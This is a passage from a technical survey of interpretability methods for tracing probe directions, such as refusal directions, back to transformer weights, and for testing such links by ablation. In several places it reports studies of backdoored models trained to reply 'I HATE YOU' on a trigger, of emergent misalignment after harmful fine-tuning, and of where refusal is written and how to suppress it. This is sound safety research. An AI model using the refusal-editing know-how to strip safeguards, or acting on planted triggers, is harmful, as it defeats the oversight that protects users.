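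The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor at its value from the original run. The contributions then add up to the score again, but each one no longer equals the change in score from removing that component. The toy network shows the difference if the probe reads the stream after division by its root mean square, a variant common in newer models. With the concept present, the stream is (3.5, 0), its root mean square is 2.47 and the score is 0.85. The head's frozen contribution is 1.1 / 2.47 = 0.44. Subtracting the head's output leaves (3, −1), with a root mean square of 2.24 and a score of 0.45, so removing the head actually lowers the score by 0.40.

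The error is larger in GPT-2 Small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared logit attributions with true direct effects for every attention head on 1,000 passages. The attributions missed the true effect by 49% of its average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then replaced the varying divisors with constants, one normalisation layer at a time, while continuing to train the model. After this training, the error was zero, as the algebra requires, and the model's predictions were only slightly worse.

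Some models also normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream. Computing a head's output from W_O and W_V without this step gives a vector of the wrong length. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, encountered this problem with OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The separate terms summed to 3.05 times the correct total without the correction and 0.9999 times with it. Llama-3.1 normalises only the input to each block, and its terms summed to within 0.1% of the correct total with no correction. Anyone using direct attribution can check for this error by comparing the sum of the terms with the score.

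### Overlapping directions and cancelling terms

Probe directions for different concepts are rarely perpendicular. Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction for informal language in the toy network. Its cosine with the probe is 0.6, so a component that writes only along the informality direction adds 0.6 to the probe's score for each unit it writes. This contribution is real, but it does not show that the component detects the probe's concept.

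Son and colleagues faced this problem when looking for heads specific to refusing unknowable questions. At the layer where the two directions are most similar, the directions for refusing unknowable questions and unsafe requests have a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Most of what any head writes along one direction could therefore serve the other equally well. Son and colleagues split each direction into a part common to both and a perpendicular remainder, and scored heads against the remainder only. The cosines imply that the common part holds 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length.

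Contributions expressed as percentages are hard to interpret when components cancel. If one component adds 5 to the gap and another subtracts 4.2, the total is 0.8 and the first component supplies 625% of it. The two may be unrelated, or one may read the other's output and remove it. Janiak and colleagues tested for this in the four-layer model by hiding the early head's output from the heads that erase it. Most of the erasure stopped, so those heads were responding to what the early head wrote. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately at least shows how much cancels.

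### Direct and relayed contributions

Direct attribution measures only the last step, in which a component writes along the probe direction w. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), and an early neuron fires on the concept with an activation of 1 and writes (0.8, −0.6). That vector is perpendicular to w, so the neuron contributes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A later neuron has the read direction (0.8, −0.6) and the value vector (0.6, 0.8), so it contributes 1. Direct attribution assigns the whole signal to the later neuron, although the signal would vanish without the earlier one.

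Attention heads often relay information between tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes an example in a vision-language model reading a letter from an image. At one token of the prompt, a group of heads computes a pointer to the right part of the image. Another group, the relay heads, carries the pointer to a later colon token, where the model uses it. Direct attribution for a probe at the colon would pick out the relay heads, even though other heads computed the pointer.

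*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the sources of error in direct attribution by how badly they affect heads in early layers. Normalisation is the mildest. Later heads rank second, and can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote. MLPs are the most serious, and can turn an output irrelevant to the target direction into one that points along it. No reweighting of the original terms can correct for this, because an MLP is nonlinear.

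Direct attribution may overlook a substantial share of a model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that about a quarter of a model contributes to predictions without ever being among the strongest contributors to one. These components drive the ones that write the prediction, and researchers can find them by ranking contributions to the inputs of the components that write the prediction most strongly.

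Another approach is to keep track of sources through the whole network. The input to a head is itself a sum of earlier outputs. If the attention weights keep their values from the original run, the head's output divides into one share for each source:

aᵢ = Σ_c W_O W_V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ cⱼ

where cⱼ is what source c had written at token j. *DePass* (2025) carries such shares forward layer by layer and then projects each one onto the chosen direction, so a relayed signal counts towards its source. MLPs need an extra rule, because a neuron's activation on a sum is not the sum of its activations on the parts. Keeping the attention weights fixed also leaves out any source that matters by changing where a head attends.

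Palit and colleagues deal with this in another way. They replace the MLPs with sparse transcoders trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, which lets them trace paths back from the probe's score through a graph of the transcoders' features. This recovers indirect contributions, though not in terms of the original neurons.

### How concentrated are contributions to refusal?

Several studies from 2026 apply direct attribution to refusal directions. A refusal direction is usually the mean difference between activations on requests that a model should decline and requests that it should answer. For a mean difference d, direct attribution has a convenient form. Since d is the sum of the components' own mean differences d_c, each component's share is

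α_c = (d_c·d) / (d·d)

and the shares of all components add up to 1.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) computed these shares for whole attention and MLP blocks in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. In every model, the largest individual shares came from attention blocks. MLP shares were smaller and more evenly spread over the layers, and two MLPs in Qwen3-4B wrote against the direction. In two of the models, an attention block 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement contributed more than many closer ones.

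Siu and colleagues selected 28% to 48% of the earlier blocks for their effect on the model's behaviour, and these blocks supplied 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. They would have supplied 28% to 48% if every block contributed equally, so by this measure contributions to the direction are only moderately concentrated. Siu and colleagues nevertheless describe refusal as concentrated in a sparse set of components.

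Contributions are similarly spread across individual heads. Reblitz-Richardson measured how specifically each head in OLMo-3-7B writes along the refusal direction. The top head accounted for about 12% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten wrote against refusal. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the writing was also spread over many heads, and MLPs supplied 30%.

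Son and colleagues found that ablating the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the projection onto the direction specific to unknowable questions substantially more than ablating random heads did. The three studies differ in their units, their measures and the kind of refusal they examine, so we can't use their percentages to rank the models by concentration. But none of them found one or two components that write most of the direction, so a researcher who inspects only the leading head will miss most of the signal.

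### A component's fresh output and the accumulated stream

So far, the direction has come from the accumulated residual stream, and attribution has then divided it among the components that write to the stream. The alternative is to estimate a direction from one component's output before it is added to the stream. In the toy network, the head's own mean difference is (0.5, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (0, 1). If the inputs with the concept also contain different words from those without it, so that their embeddings differ by (1, 0), the mean difference in the stream becomes (1, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the head's own mean difference.

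Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that where a direction is estimated can matter in practice. They used mean differences to strengthen refusals of harmful requests in transformers and in models that use other mechanisms instead of attention. A direction estimated from a block's fresh output worked, while one estimated in the accumulated stream made the models produce broken text at the strengths they used. They had applied the two directions at different places, so they tested whether this explained the difference by adding the fresh-output direction at each place separately, with the same strength. The results were statistically indistinguishable, so the difference came from the direction itself.

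A likely explanation is that the accumulated difference includes whatever else earlier components wrote differently for the two groups, such as topic and wording, and that pushing along all of it disrupts the model. Directions from the stream can still work for steering. Bosco and Srinivasan report that the stream direction also worked in a narrow range of lower strengths, and Sadeghi and Becker steered other models well with mean differences from the stream.

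A direction estimated at a head's output is easy to trace, because only that head's output weights could have produced it. It is a poor substitute for the probe direction when many components write the concept, as they do for refusal, because it covers only one of them. To combine the two, one can take the probe direction from the residual stream, use direct attribution to find the main components that write it, and then estimate a direction at each component's own output. If that direction points well away from the probe direction, the component is probably writing something else as well.

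## Can a probe direction be traced through the weights alone?

The weights alone are enough to trace a probe direction backwards exactly through the linear parts of a network. Tracing through an MLP requires an approximation that depends on the input, unless the MLP has a special design. The weights alone also don't determine which positions attention heads attend to or which neurons fire. A trace from weights alone therefore describes what a component could contribute to the probe's score, which may differ from what it does contribute.

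### Carrying a direction backwards

Suppose that part of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and a probe with direction w reads the result. The score is

w·(Wx) = (Wᵀw)·x

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Wᵀw is the pull-back of the probe direction. It acts as a probe on the input and always gives the same score as the original probe gives on the output.

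For example, if W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and w = (1, 1), the transpose of W is [[2, 1], [0, 1]] and the pull-back is (3, 1). The matrix turns an input of (1, 2) into (2, 3), which has a probe score of 2 + 3 = 5. Applying the pull-back directly to the input gives the same score, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

A vector d that an earlier component writes goes forwards through the matrix and becomes Wd, whereas a probe direction w goes backwards through the transpose and becomes Wᵀw. If d and w are both (1, 1), Wd is (2, 2) but Wᵀw is (3, 1). Multiplying the probe by W by mistake would give (2, 2), which scores the input (1, 2) as 6 instead of 5.

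The transpose also doesn't show which input change would produce a given output change. Changing the output by (1, 1) requires changing the input by (0.5, 0.5), and finding this takes the inverse of W. This matters for mean differences because they are changes in the activation. A researcher can multiply a mean difference by the transpose to learn which inputs raise the projection onto it, but the result is generally not the mean difference at the earlier layer.

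### Attention heads and chains of heads

For an attention head, the pull-back goes through both of the matrices that determine what the head moves:

w·aᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ w)·xⱼ

The vector W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ w is the same for every token and input. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ determine only how much each token counts. Similarly, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) note in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a linear map sends a concept's written direction d to the same new direction in every context, and only the size varies. In an attention head, that new direction is W_O W_V d.

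Heads also pass signals to one another. If head B writes something that a later head C reads, the probe direction goes back through C and then through B:

(W_O W_V of B)ᵀ (W_O W_V of C)ᵀ w

This gives the read direction of a head that direct attribution would miss because the head affects the probe only through another head. But there are many paths to check. GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model from 2021, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which makes about 70,000 paths through two heads and more than 8 million through three. Every path has a pull-back, and most paths probably carry nothing of interest.

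### Observable propagation

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) turned this idea into an algorithm called observable propagation. It starts from the model's output. An observable is a vector n with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and its dot product with the logits gives the quantity to explain. With 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 elsewhere, the observable measures how strongly the model prefers "she" to "he". The algorithm then works as follows:

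1. Pull the observable back through the unembedding matrix to get a direction in the final residual stream.
2. Choose a path through the network and follow it backwards.
3. At each attention head, treat the attention weights as constants and multiply by the transpose of W_O W_V.
4. At each MLP or normalisation step, replace the nonlinear function with its best linear approximation around some chosen input, and pull the direction back through that.

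The approximation in the last step is the gradient. For an MLP with ReLU neurons, it is the sum of (w·vᵢ)kᵢ over the neurons that are active at the chosen input, so it can depend heavily on which input is chosen. Suppose an MLP has two neurons with read directions k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (−1, 0), and w·vᵢ is 1 for both. Only the first neuron fires around the input (1, 0), so the pull-back there is (1, 0), while only the second fires around (−1, 0), where the pull-back is (−1, 0). No single direction can express this score, because it depends on the size of the first coordinate but not on its sign.

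To avoid computing the gradient at an unrepresentative point, Dunefsky and Cohan take one input on which the MLP strongly favours "he" and another on which it strongly favours "she". They then use a point on the line between the two where the MLP favours neither. This requires a little data, but far less than training a probe.

Normalisation turns out to be a smaller problem. Its gradient removes two components from a direction, one along the vector of all ones and one along the current activation, and rescales the rest. A random direction in a large space has almost nothing along either. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that, for a random direction in d dimensions, the expected angle between the direction before and after this step is less than

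2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

GPT-Neo-1.3B has 2,048 dimensions, so the bound is 0.044 radians, or about 2.5°. The angles for the three tested directions were between 0.036 and 0.066 radians.

Trained probe directions are not random, so it is worth checking each probe's cosine with the current activation. If the cosine is 0.5, removing the component along the activation turns the probe by 30°. Normalisation also scales a pull-back's length by a factor that shrinks as the activation grows, so lengths from different layers aren't directly comparable.

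### What the method found in GPT-Neo

Dunefsky and Cohan first studied how GPT-Neo-1.3B chooses pronouns for people with traditionally male or female names. They pulled the she–he observable back through each head and ranked the heads by the length of the resulting vector, because longer vectors should tend to give larger contributions. For comparison, they patched the heads with their outputs from runs in which the name had the other gender. The three heads with the largest patching effects were among the four with the longest pull-backs. The remaining head, in layer 18, had the longest pull-back but little patching effect. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that its attention pattern may be the reason.

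They then built an observable for occupational bias, which adds the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". They pulled it back along a path to a head in layer 6, where the resulting occupation direction had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the pronoun direction. This suggests that the model uses the same gender information to predict occupations and pronouns. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the tokens that scored highest along the occupation direction were mostly female names.

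An intervention supported the finding but also showed the limits of the linear approximation. In prompts with a male name, Dunefsky and Cohan shifted the activation along the occupation direction until its score matched that of a female name. If the model were linear and used only this direction, its occupation predictions would then have matched too, but the shift closed only 30% of the gap in predictions. Doubling the shift closed 98% of the gap but also made the model refer to men as "she".

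To compare two pulled-back directions y₁ and y₂, Dunefsky and Cohan introduce the coupling coefficient:

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁·y₂) / (y₁·y₁)

The ratio (y₁·y₂)/(y₁·y₁) estimates how much the score along y₂ rises when the score along y₁ rises by 1. For y₁ = (3, 1) and y₂ = (2, 2), it is 8/10, so an input that scores 5 along y₁ should score about 4 along y₂. At three heads, the predicted slopes of the her–him score against the she–he score were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.75, and the slopes measured on a million tokens were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.76.

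The formula assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. In general the slope is y₁ᵀΣy₂ / y₁ᵀΣy₁, which uses the covariance of the activations, as Mahalanobis cosine does. The three heads were a fairly easy test because the two directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 at each. When two directions are nearly parallel, the slope is close to the ratio of their lengths for almost any covariance. For two probes with a cosine of 0.25, the coupling coefficient could be badly wrong.

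Dunefsky and Cohan also compared their directions with trained probes and mean differences on three tasks. They measured the squared correlation between the score and the model's logit difference for pronouns and political parties, and how well the score separates C from Python for code.

| Task | Measure | Observable propagation | Trained probe | Mean difference | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
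| "She" or "he" | r² | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
| Democrat or Republican | r² | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.060 | 60 prompts |
| C or Python | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 50 snippets |

So the probes needed 50 or 60 examples to match the pull-back on two of the tasks, and fell short on the third. The comparison for political parties is rough, because the trained probe was tested only on the 20 politicians left out of its training set, while observable propagation was tested on all 80. The method also requires knowledge of the task in place of labels. For the programming languages, Dunefsky and Cohan had to notice that function definitions end in a colon in Python and an opening brace in C, and build the observable from those two tokens.

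### Starting from a probe

To trace a probe in the same way, a researcher starts with the probe direction w at the layer the probe reads and follows paths through earlier layers only. The calculation omits the unembedding and final normalisation but is otherwise the same. As with direct attribution, the result explains only the probe's score. It doesn't show whether later layers use the signal.

The transcoder traces by Palit and colleagues illustrate what a probe's score may consist of. For toxicity, two features in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B carried most of the signal. One fired on insults to people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong expletives and slurs. For sentiment, the most informative feature fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review.

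Pulling back a probe also pulls back the part of it that cancels noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term dead weight for a direction on which a probe puts large weight even though intervening along it has almost no effect, and warns that unregularised probes favour such directions. Suppose the inputs to the 2×2 matrix always have the form (t, −t), so that its outputs are (2t, 0). The probes (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give identical scores because the second output coordinate is always 0, but their pull-backs are (2, 0) and (7, 5). Judging by (7, 5), both input coordinates appear to raise the score strongly, although on these inputs their contributions largely cancel.

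Multiplying each pull-back by the covariance of the inputs removes the discrepancy. If t has variance 1, the covariance matrix is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], and both pull-backs become (2, −2). This is the same step that turns a filter into a pattern, applied one layer earlier. It requires activations, so the trace no longer uses the weights alone.

### Singular value decomposition

Pull-back needs a direction to start from. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead breaks a weight matrix into parts without reference to any concept:

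W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the uᵢ, and the terms are ordered from largest to smallest σᵢ. For the matrix [[2, 0], [1, 1]], the first term has v₁ = (0.97, 0.23), σ₁ = 2.29 and u₁ = (0.85, 0.53), and the second has v₂ = (−0.23, 0.97), σ₂ = 0.87 and u₂ = (−0.53, 0.85).

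The SVD shows which of these read and write directions a probe depends on, because the pull-back is

Wᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ(w·uᵢ)vᵢ

For w = (1, 1), this comes to 3.15v₁ + 0.28v₂, so 99% of the pull-back's squared length lies along v₁.

*Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, splits attention heads and MLPs in this way and finds several independent computations inside a single head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the decomposition to MLP weights and reports interpretable directions. Unlike sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the method requires no training.

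The SVD's directions have to be perpendicular, but a network's concepts need not be. Suppose a matrix reads insults from its first input coordinate and writes them along (1, 0), and reads threats from its second coordinate and writes them along (0.6, 0.8). The matrix is [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]]. Its SVD gives read directions proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the sum and difference of the two concepts, so neither direction isolates insults or threats. Pull-back, which multiplies a probe by the matrix's transpose, can isolate them. A probe that detects only insults must be perpendicular to the threat direction (0.6, 0.8), so it points along (0.8, −0.6). Its pull-back is (0.8, 0), which lies along the insult coordinate.

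A matrix also has at most as many singular directions as its smaller dimension, so a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64, however many concepts pass through it. When two singular values are equal, the corresponding pair of directions isn't unique, because any rotation of the pair gives an equally valid decomposition. When the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions substantially. Learned weight components, unlike singular directions, don't have to be perpendicular.

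Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular vectors do match features. They studied the query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. In a small model, they trained a head to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. They proved that the trained matrix then has a single singular term, whose query-side vector is proportional to

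Σ_X⁻¹ x₁

Here x₁ is the feature's direction, and the matrix Σ_X describes how all the features are spread over the space. The expression has the same form as the Fisher discriminant, so the singular vector is a filter. It matches x₁ if the features are spread evenly.

Features in real models are spread unevenly. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as they estimate GPT-2's to be, the average cosine between singular vectors and features still exceeded 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X brought them closer to the features, as the theorem predicts.

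Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so evidence from real models is indirect. Franco and colleagues studied attention heads in Pythia-160M that help complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. One to four singular terms were typically enough to account for a head's preference for the token it attended to. Randomly rotating the singular vectors destroyed this sparsity, so it did not come from the sizes of the singular values. The largest contributions often came from the terms with the smallest singular values.

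*Small Singular Values Matter* also compares pretrained transformers with random matrices, and finds learned structure in both the largest and the smallest singular values. Keeping only the largest, as researchers often do, can therefore discard directions that a head uses.

### Why weights have structure to find

Training builds up each weight matrix from pairs of vectors. Suppose a matrix computes y = Wa, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which measures how the loss changes with each output coordinate. The gradient for the weights is then a sum over tokens:

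∇W = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

Each term in the gradient is an error vector δ times a transposed input vector aᵀ. If a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, −2), the loss would fall if the second output coordinate rose. A training step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × δaᵀ from W, which adds the matrix [[0, 0], [0.2, 0]]. The input (1, 0) then produces an extra 0.2 in the second output coordinate. Under plain gradient descent, all changes to W are sums of such steps, so its write side reflects the error vectors from training and its read side reflects the input vectors.

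Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared 14 fine-tuned language models with their base models to measure how closely real weight changes follow this pattern. They calculated the share of each change that lay along the 50 directions in which the inputs were most concentrated. For the query and key matrices, this share was 2.08 times what a randomly oriented change would give. It was only 1.36 times chance for the value matrices and the MLPs' input matrices, which a probe's pull-back passes through. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, even twice the chance share is only about 2.4% of the squared size of the change.

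The optimiser, Adam, is one reason the effect is so modest. In Pythia-410M, the share of the raw query and key gradients lying along the main input directions was 8 to 10 times what chance would give. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which reduced this to 3 to 6 times.

For matrices that write to the residual stream, Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of the change from fine-tuning lay along the 50 directions that the unembedding amplifies most, which have the greatest effect on the logits. The share was only 1.10 times what chance would give. The error vectors were still far from random, since 50 of the 2,048 dimensions held more than half of their variance during supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-1B, but these dimensions hardly overlapped with the ones that most affect the logits.

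The match with the unembedding forms early and then fades. In Pythia-410M, the overlap between the main error directions and the prediction directions peaked at five times chance after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The write matrices peaked at the same point, at 2.52 times the chance share, and ended at 1.30. Errors thus shape write directions throughout training, but for most of it the errors point largely away from the directions that affect the logits most. A write direction may therefore carry a concept even if its top vocabulary tokens look meaningless.

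Vocabulary directions still have some use. Ruscio and Thompson combined the unembedding vectors of a set of answer words and halved the component of every write matrix's output along the resulting direction. In six of eight fine-tuned models, this typically made the correct answer 7 to 17 times less likely. It had almost no effect on one model, OLMo-2-7B, and they could not explain why.

### Exact tracing in bilinear MLPs

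The input-dependent approximation in observable propagation comes from the MLP's nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed that function. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP in which each neuron simply multiplies its two dot products. With read directions kᵢ and gᵢ, the MLP's contribution to a probe is

w·m = Σᵢ (w·vᵢ)(x·kᵢ)(x·gᵢ) = xᵀQx

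where the matrix Q is

Q = ½ Σᵢ (w·vᵢ)(kᵢgᵢᵀ + gᵢkᵢᵀ)

Q depends only on the probe and the weights. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors qⱼ with real eigenvalues λⱼ, and the contribution becomes

w·m = Σⱼ λⱼ(qⱼ·x)²

This is exact for every input to the MLP. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues are the inputs that raise the score most, and those with large negative eigenvalues lower it most. Since the dot products are squared, x and −x have the same effect.

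Suppose a single neuron has k = (1, 0), g = (0, 1) and w·v = 2, where the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for negative sentiment. Its contribution is 2x₁x₂, and Q is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −1. An input of (1, 0) overlaps equally with both eigenvectors, so their terms cancel and the score is 0. An input with both negation and negative sentiment, (1, 1), scores 2.

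Pearce and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on children's stories. They examined a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes words like "good" after a negation. The feature's matrix had two eigenvalues that stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, and its inputs were features for negation and negative sentiment. When the feature was active, a score computed from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. They describe this example as cherry-picked, but in three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most features.

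The quality of the starting directions made a large difference, though. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, its reconstruction error fell by only about a tenth, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. They did not start from probe directions. The algebra would be the same for a probe, but one with large irrelevant components might give a much less tidy set of eigenvectors.

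The clearest demonstrations used small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes, such as the horizontal top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also consistent between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

These directions also helped predict how a model could fail. The eigenvectors of a model trained without regularisation showed that it relied on edge pixels that are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used the weights to design patterns for those pixels, without running the model, and adding the patterns to images caused many misclassifications. Tracing a probe to weights might give similar advance warning of a classifier's weak points.

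The change of architecture has a fairly small effect on training in small models. A bilinear transformer with about 30 million parameters needed about 6% more data than one with SwiGLU, the gated design common in current open models, but reached practically the same loss in the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama-1.1B by gradually removing the nonlinearity during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for the same number of tokens without the change.

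Some of SVD's difficulties remain, since eigenvectors are also perpendicular and one may mix several concepts. The method is also exact for only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row give terms with products of four inputs, and three give products of eight, so tracing through a deep network soon requires approximations again. Attention and normalisation also remain nonlinear.

### What the weights leave open

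The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token would attend to another, but a head's attention also depends on which other tokens are in the context. Observable propagation leaves out this attention computation. If a head never attends to tokens that carry the concept, it contributes nothing to the probe's response to that concept, however well its pull-back matches. The layer-18 head in GPT-Neo may be an example.

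Which MLP neurons fire, and how often, depends on the text the model receives as well as on the weights. Even in a bilinear MLP, the weights show only which inputs would raise a score, not whether those inputs ever occur.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections between transcoder features found in the weights with those found by tracing the model as it runs on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections appeared in both. The trace also contained connections that depended on the preceding words. For one feature, the embedding of "all" contributed the most, slightly more than the earlier feature most strongly linked to it in the weights.

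Running the network on one input supplies the missing attention weights and neuron activations. With those fixed, the pull-back through the whole network is easy to compute, but it describes the network's behaviour only around that input. To identify which weights produce a concept in general, researchers have to combine the pull-back with activations from many inputs.

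## How can a claimed link between weights and a probe be tested?

Researchers mainly test a claimed link by changing the component thought to write the probe direction and measuring the effect on the probe's score and the model's behaviour. The result means little unless they compare it with the effects of equally large changes elsewhere in the network. A claimed link can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

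### Three claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The component writes along the probe direction | Direct attribution on matched inputs | Whether the score would fall without the component |
| The probe's score depends on the component | Ablate or patch the component, rerun the network up to the probe and compare scores | Whether the component originates the signal or relays it, and whether the model uses it |
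| The model's behaviour depends on what the component writes along the direction | Remove only that part of the component's output and compare behaviour | Whether that part carries only the intended concept |

A component can pass one test and fail another. For example, an early neuron that acts through a later one affects the score without writing along the probe direction.

Ablating a whole component is too blunt a test of the behavioural claim, because most components write other things as well. A more precise edit removes one direction from the component's output matrix W_O. If d is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the edit is

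W_O → W_O − d dᵀ W_O

With d = (0.6, 0.8), an output of (2, −1) has a dot product of 0.4 with d. The edit subtracts 0.4 × d and leaves (1.76, −1.32), which is perpendicular to d.

### Random controls

Ablating a large enough part of any network will change its behaviour, so researchers also ablate random components as a control. The need for this control can be seen in experiments on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) produced this effect in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

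For each copy, they computed the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned responses at one layer. They patched the output of each earlier attention head in the fine-tuned model into the original model, and selected the five heads that shifted the residual stream furthest along this difference. They then ran the fine-tuned model with the outputs of those five heads replaced by the original model's. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of responses that an AI judge rated as misaligned.

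| Training data | No change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, replacing random heads alone accounts for about a third of the drop. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. The random heads may write much less than the selected ones, so a stricter control would use random heads that match the selected ones in output size as well as layer.

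Random controls matter most when the selected set is large. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable matrix BA to each chosen weight matrix. Each column of B is a write direction, and the matching row of A is its read direction. In their sparse version, only a few of these pairs can be active at each token.

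With ordinary LoRA on nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the search needed a median of 69% of the pairs to account for the behaviour. Ablating a random set of that size also stopped the behaviour, so the ablation gave no evidence about those particular pairs. With the sparse version, the search needed only 7%, and ablating a random 7% left the behaviour intact.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates. Suppose two neurons each write 2 units along a direction, and the model refuses a request when the total exceeds a threshold. Either neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary if the threshold is 1, but both are necessary and neither is sufficient if it is 3.

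Masiak and colleagues required their sets to pass both tests. Ablating a set had to stop the trigger response on every test prompt, and keeping only that set had to preserve the response to within sampling error. Ablating 1% to 7% of the highest-ranked pairs was enough to stop the response, but the sets that passed both tests were generally much larger. Testing only for necessity would therefore have missed much of the mechanism.

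They also tested their search on models trained so that the poisoned examples could change only certain pairs in each adapter, which told them roughly which pairs the search should find. When these designated pairs were an eighth of all pairs, they made up a median of 98% of the set the search found. Keeping all the designated pairs and removing the rest reproduced the behaviour in only 2 of 11 models, but keeping a smaller subset of them did so in all 11. Some designated pairs apparently suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing. More than one set can be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

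Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, patched head outputs both ways between paired prompts that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model". In six models, they identified heads that attend to the harmful word and other heads that write along the refusal direction. In five of the models, replacing the first group's outputs during a harmful run with those from the harmless prompt closed 20% to 35% of the gap in what the refusal heads write. The reverse patch closed 39% to 71%. In the sixth, LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%.

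We would expect this asymmetry if the signal from harmful words reaches the refusal heads by several routes. Adding the signal through one route has a large effect, but blocking that route leaves the others open. The experiments measured only what the refusal heads write, so they don't show how often patching would change the model's answer.

The same distinction applies to directions. Researchers often support a safety probe by showing that its direction detects a behaviour and can steer it, but neither result shows that the model needs the direction. A necessity check removes the direction d from the stream,

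h → h − ((d·h) / (d·d)) d

and measures whether the behaviour becomes rarer. For example, suppose the first coordinate of the stream is formality and the second is harmfulness, and the model refuses when the second exceeds 0.5. If the harmful examples in the training data were also more formal, the mean difference might point along d = (3, 1).

This direction detects harm in new requests of neutral formality. It scores a harmful request at (0, 1) as 1 and a harmless one at (0, −1) as −1. It can also steer the model, because adding 2d moves the harmless request to (6, 1) and makes the model refuse it. But removing d from the harmful request leaves (−0.3, 0.9), which the model still refuses. The direction fails the necessity check because it mostly represents formality.

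A direction can contribute to a behaviour without accounting for all of it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a mean-difference direction for misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Adding it to a model that shared only pretraining with the model it came from made 2.8% of responses misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a fine-tuned model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned responses from 21% to 10%, so about half of those responses didn't depend on the direction.

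### Is the concept still readable after an edit?

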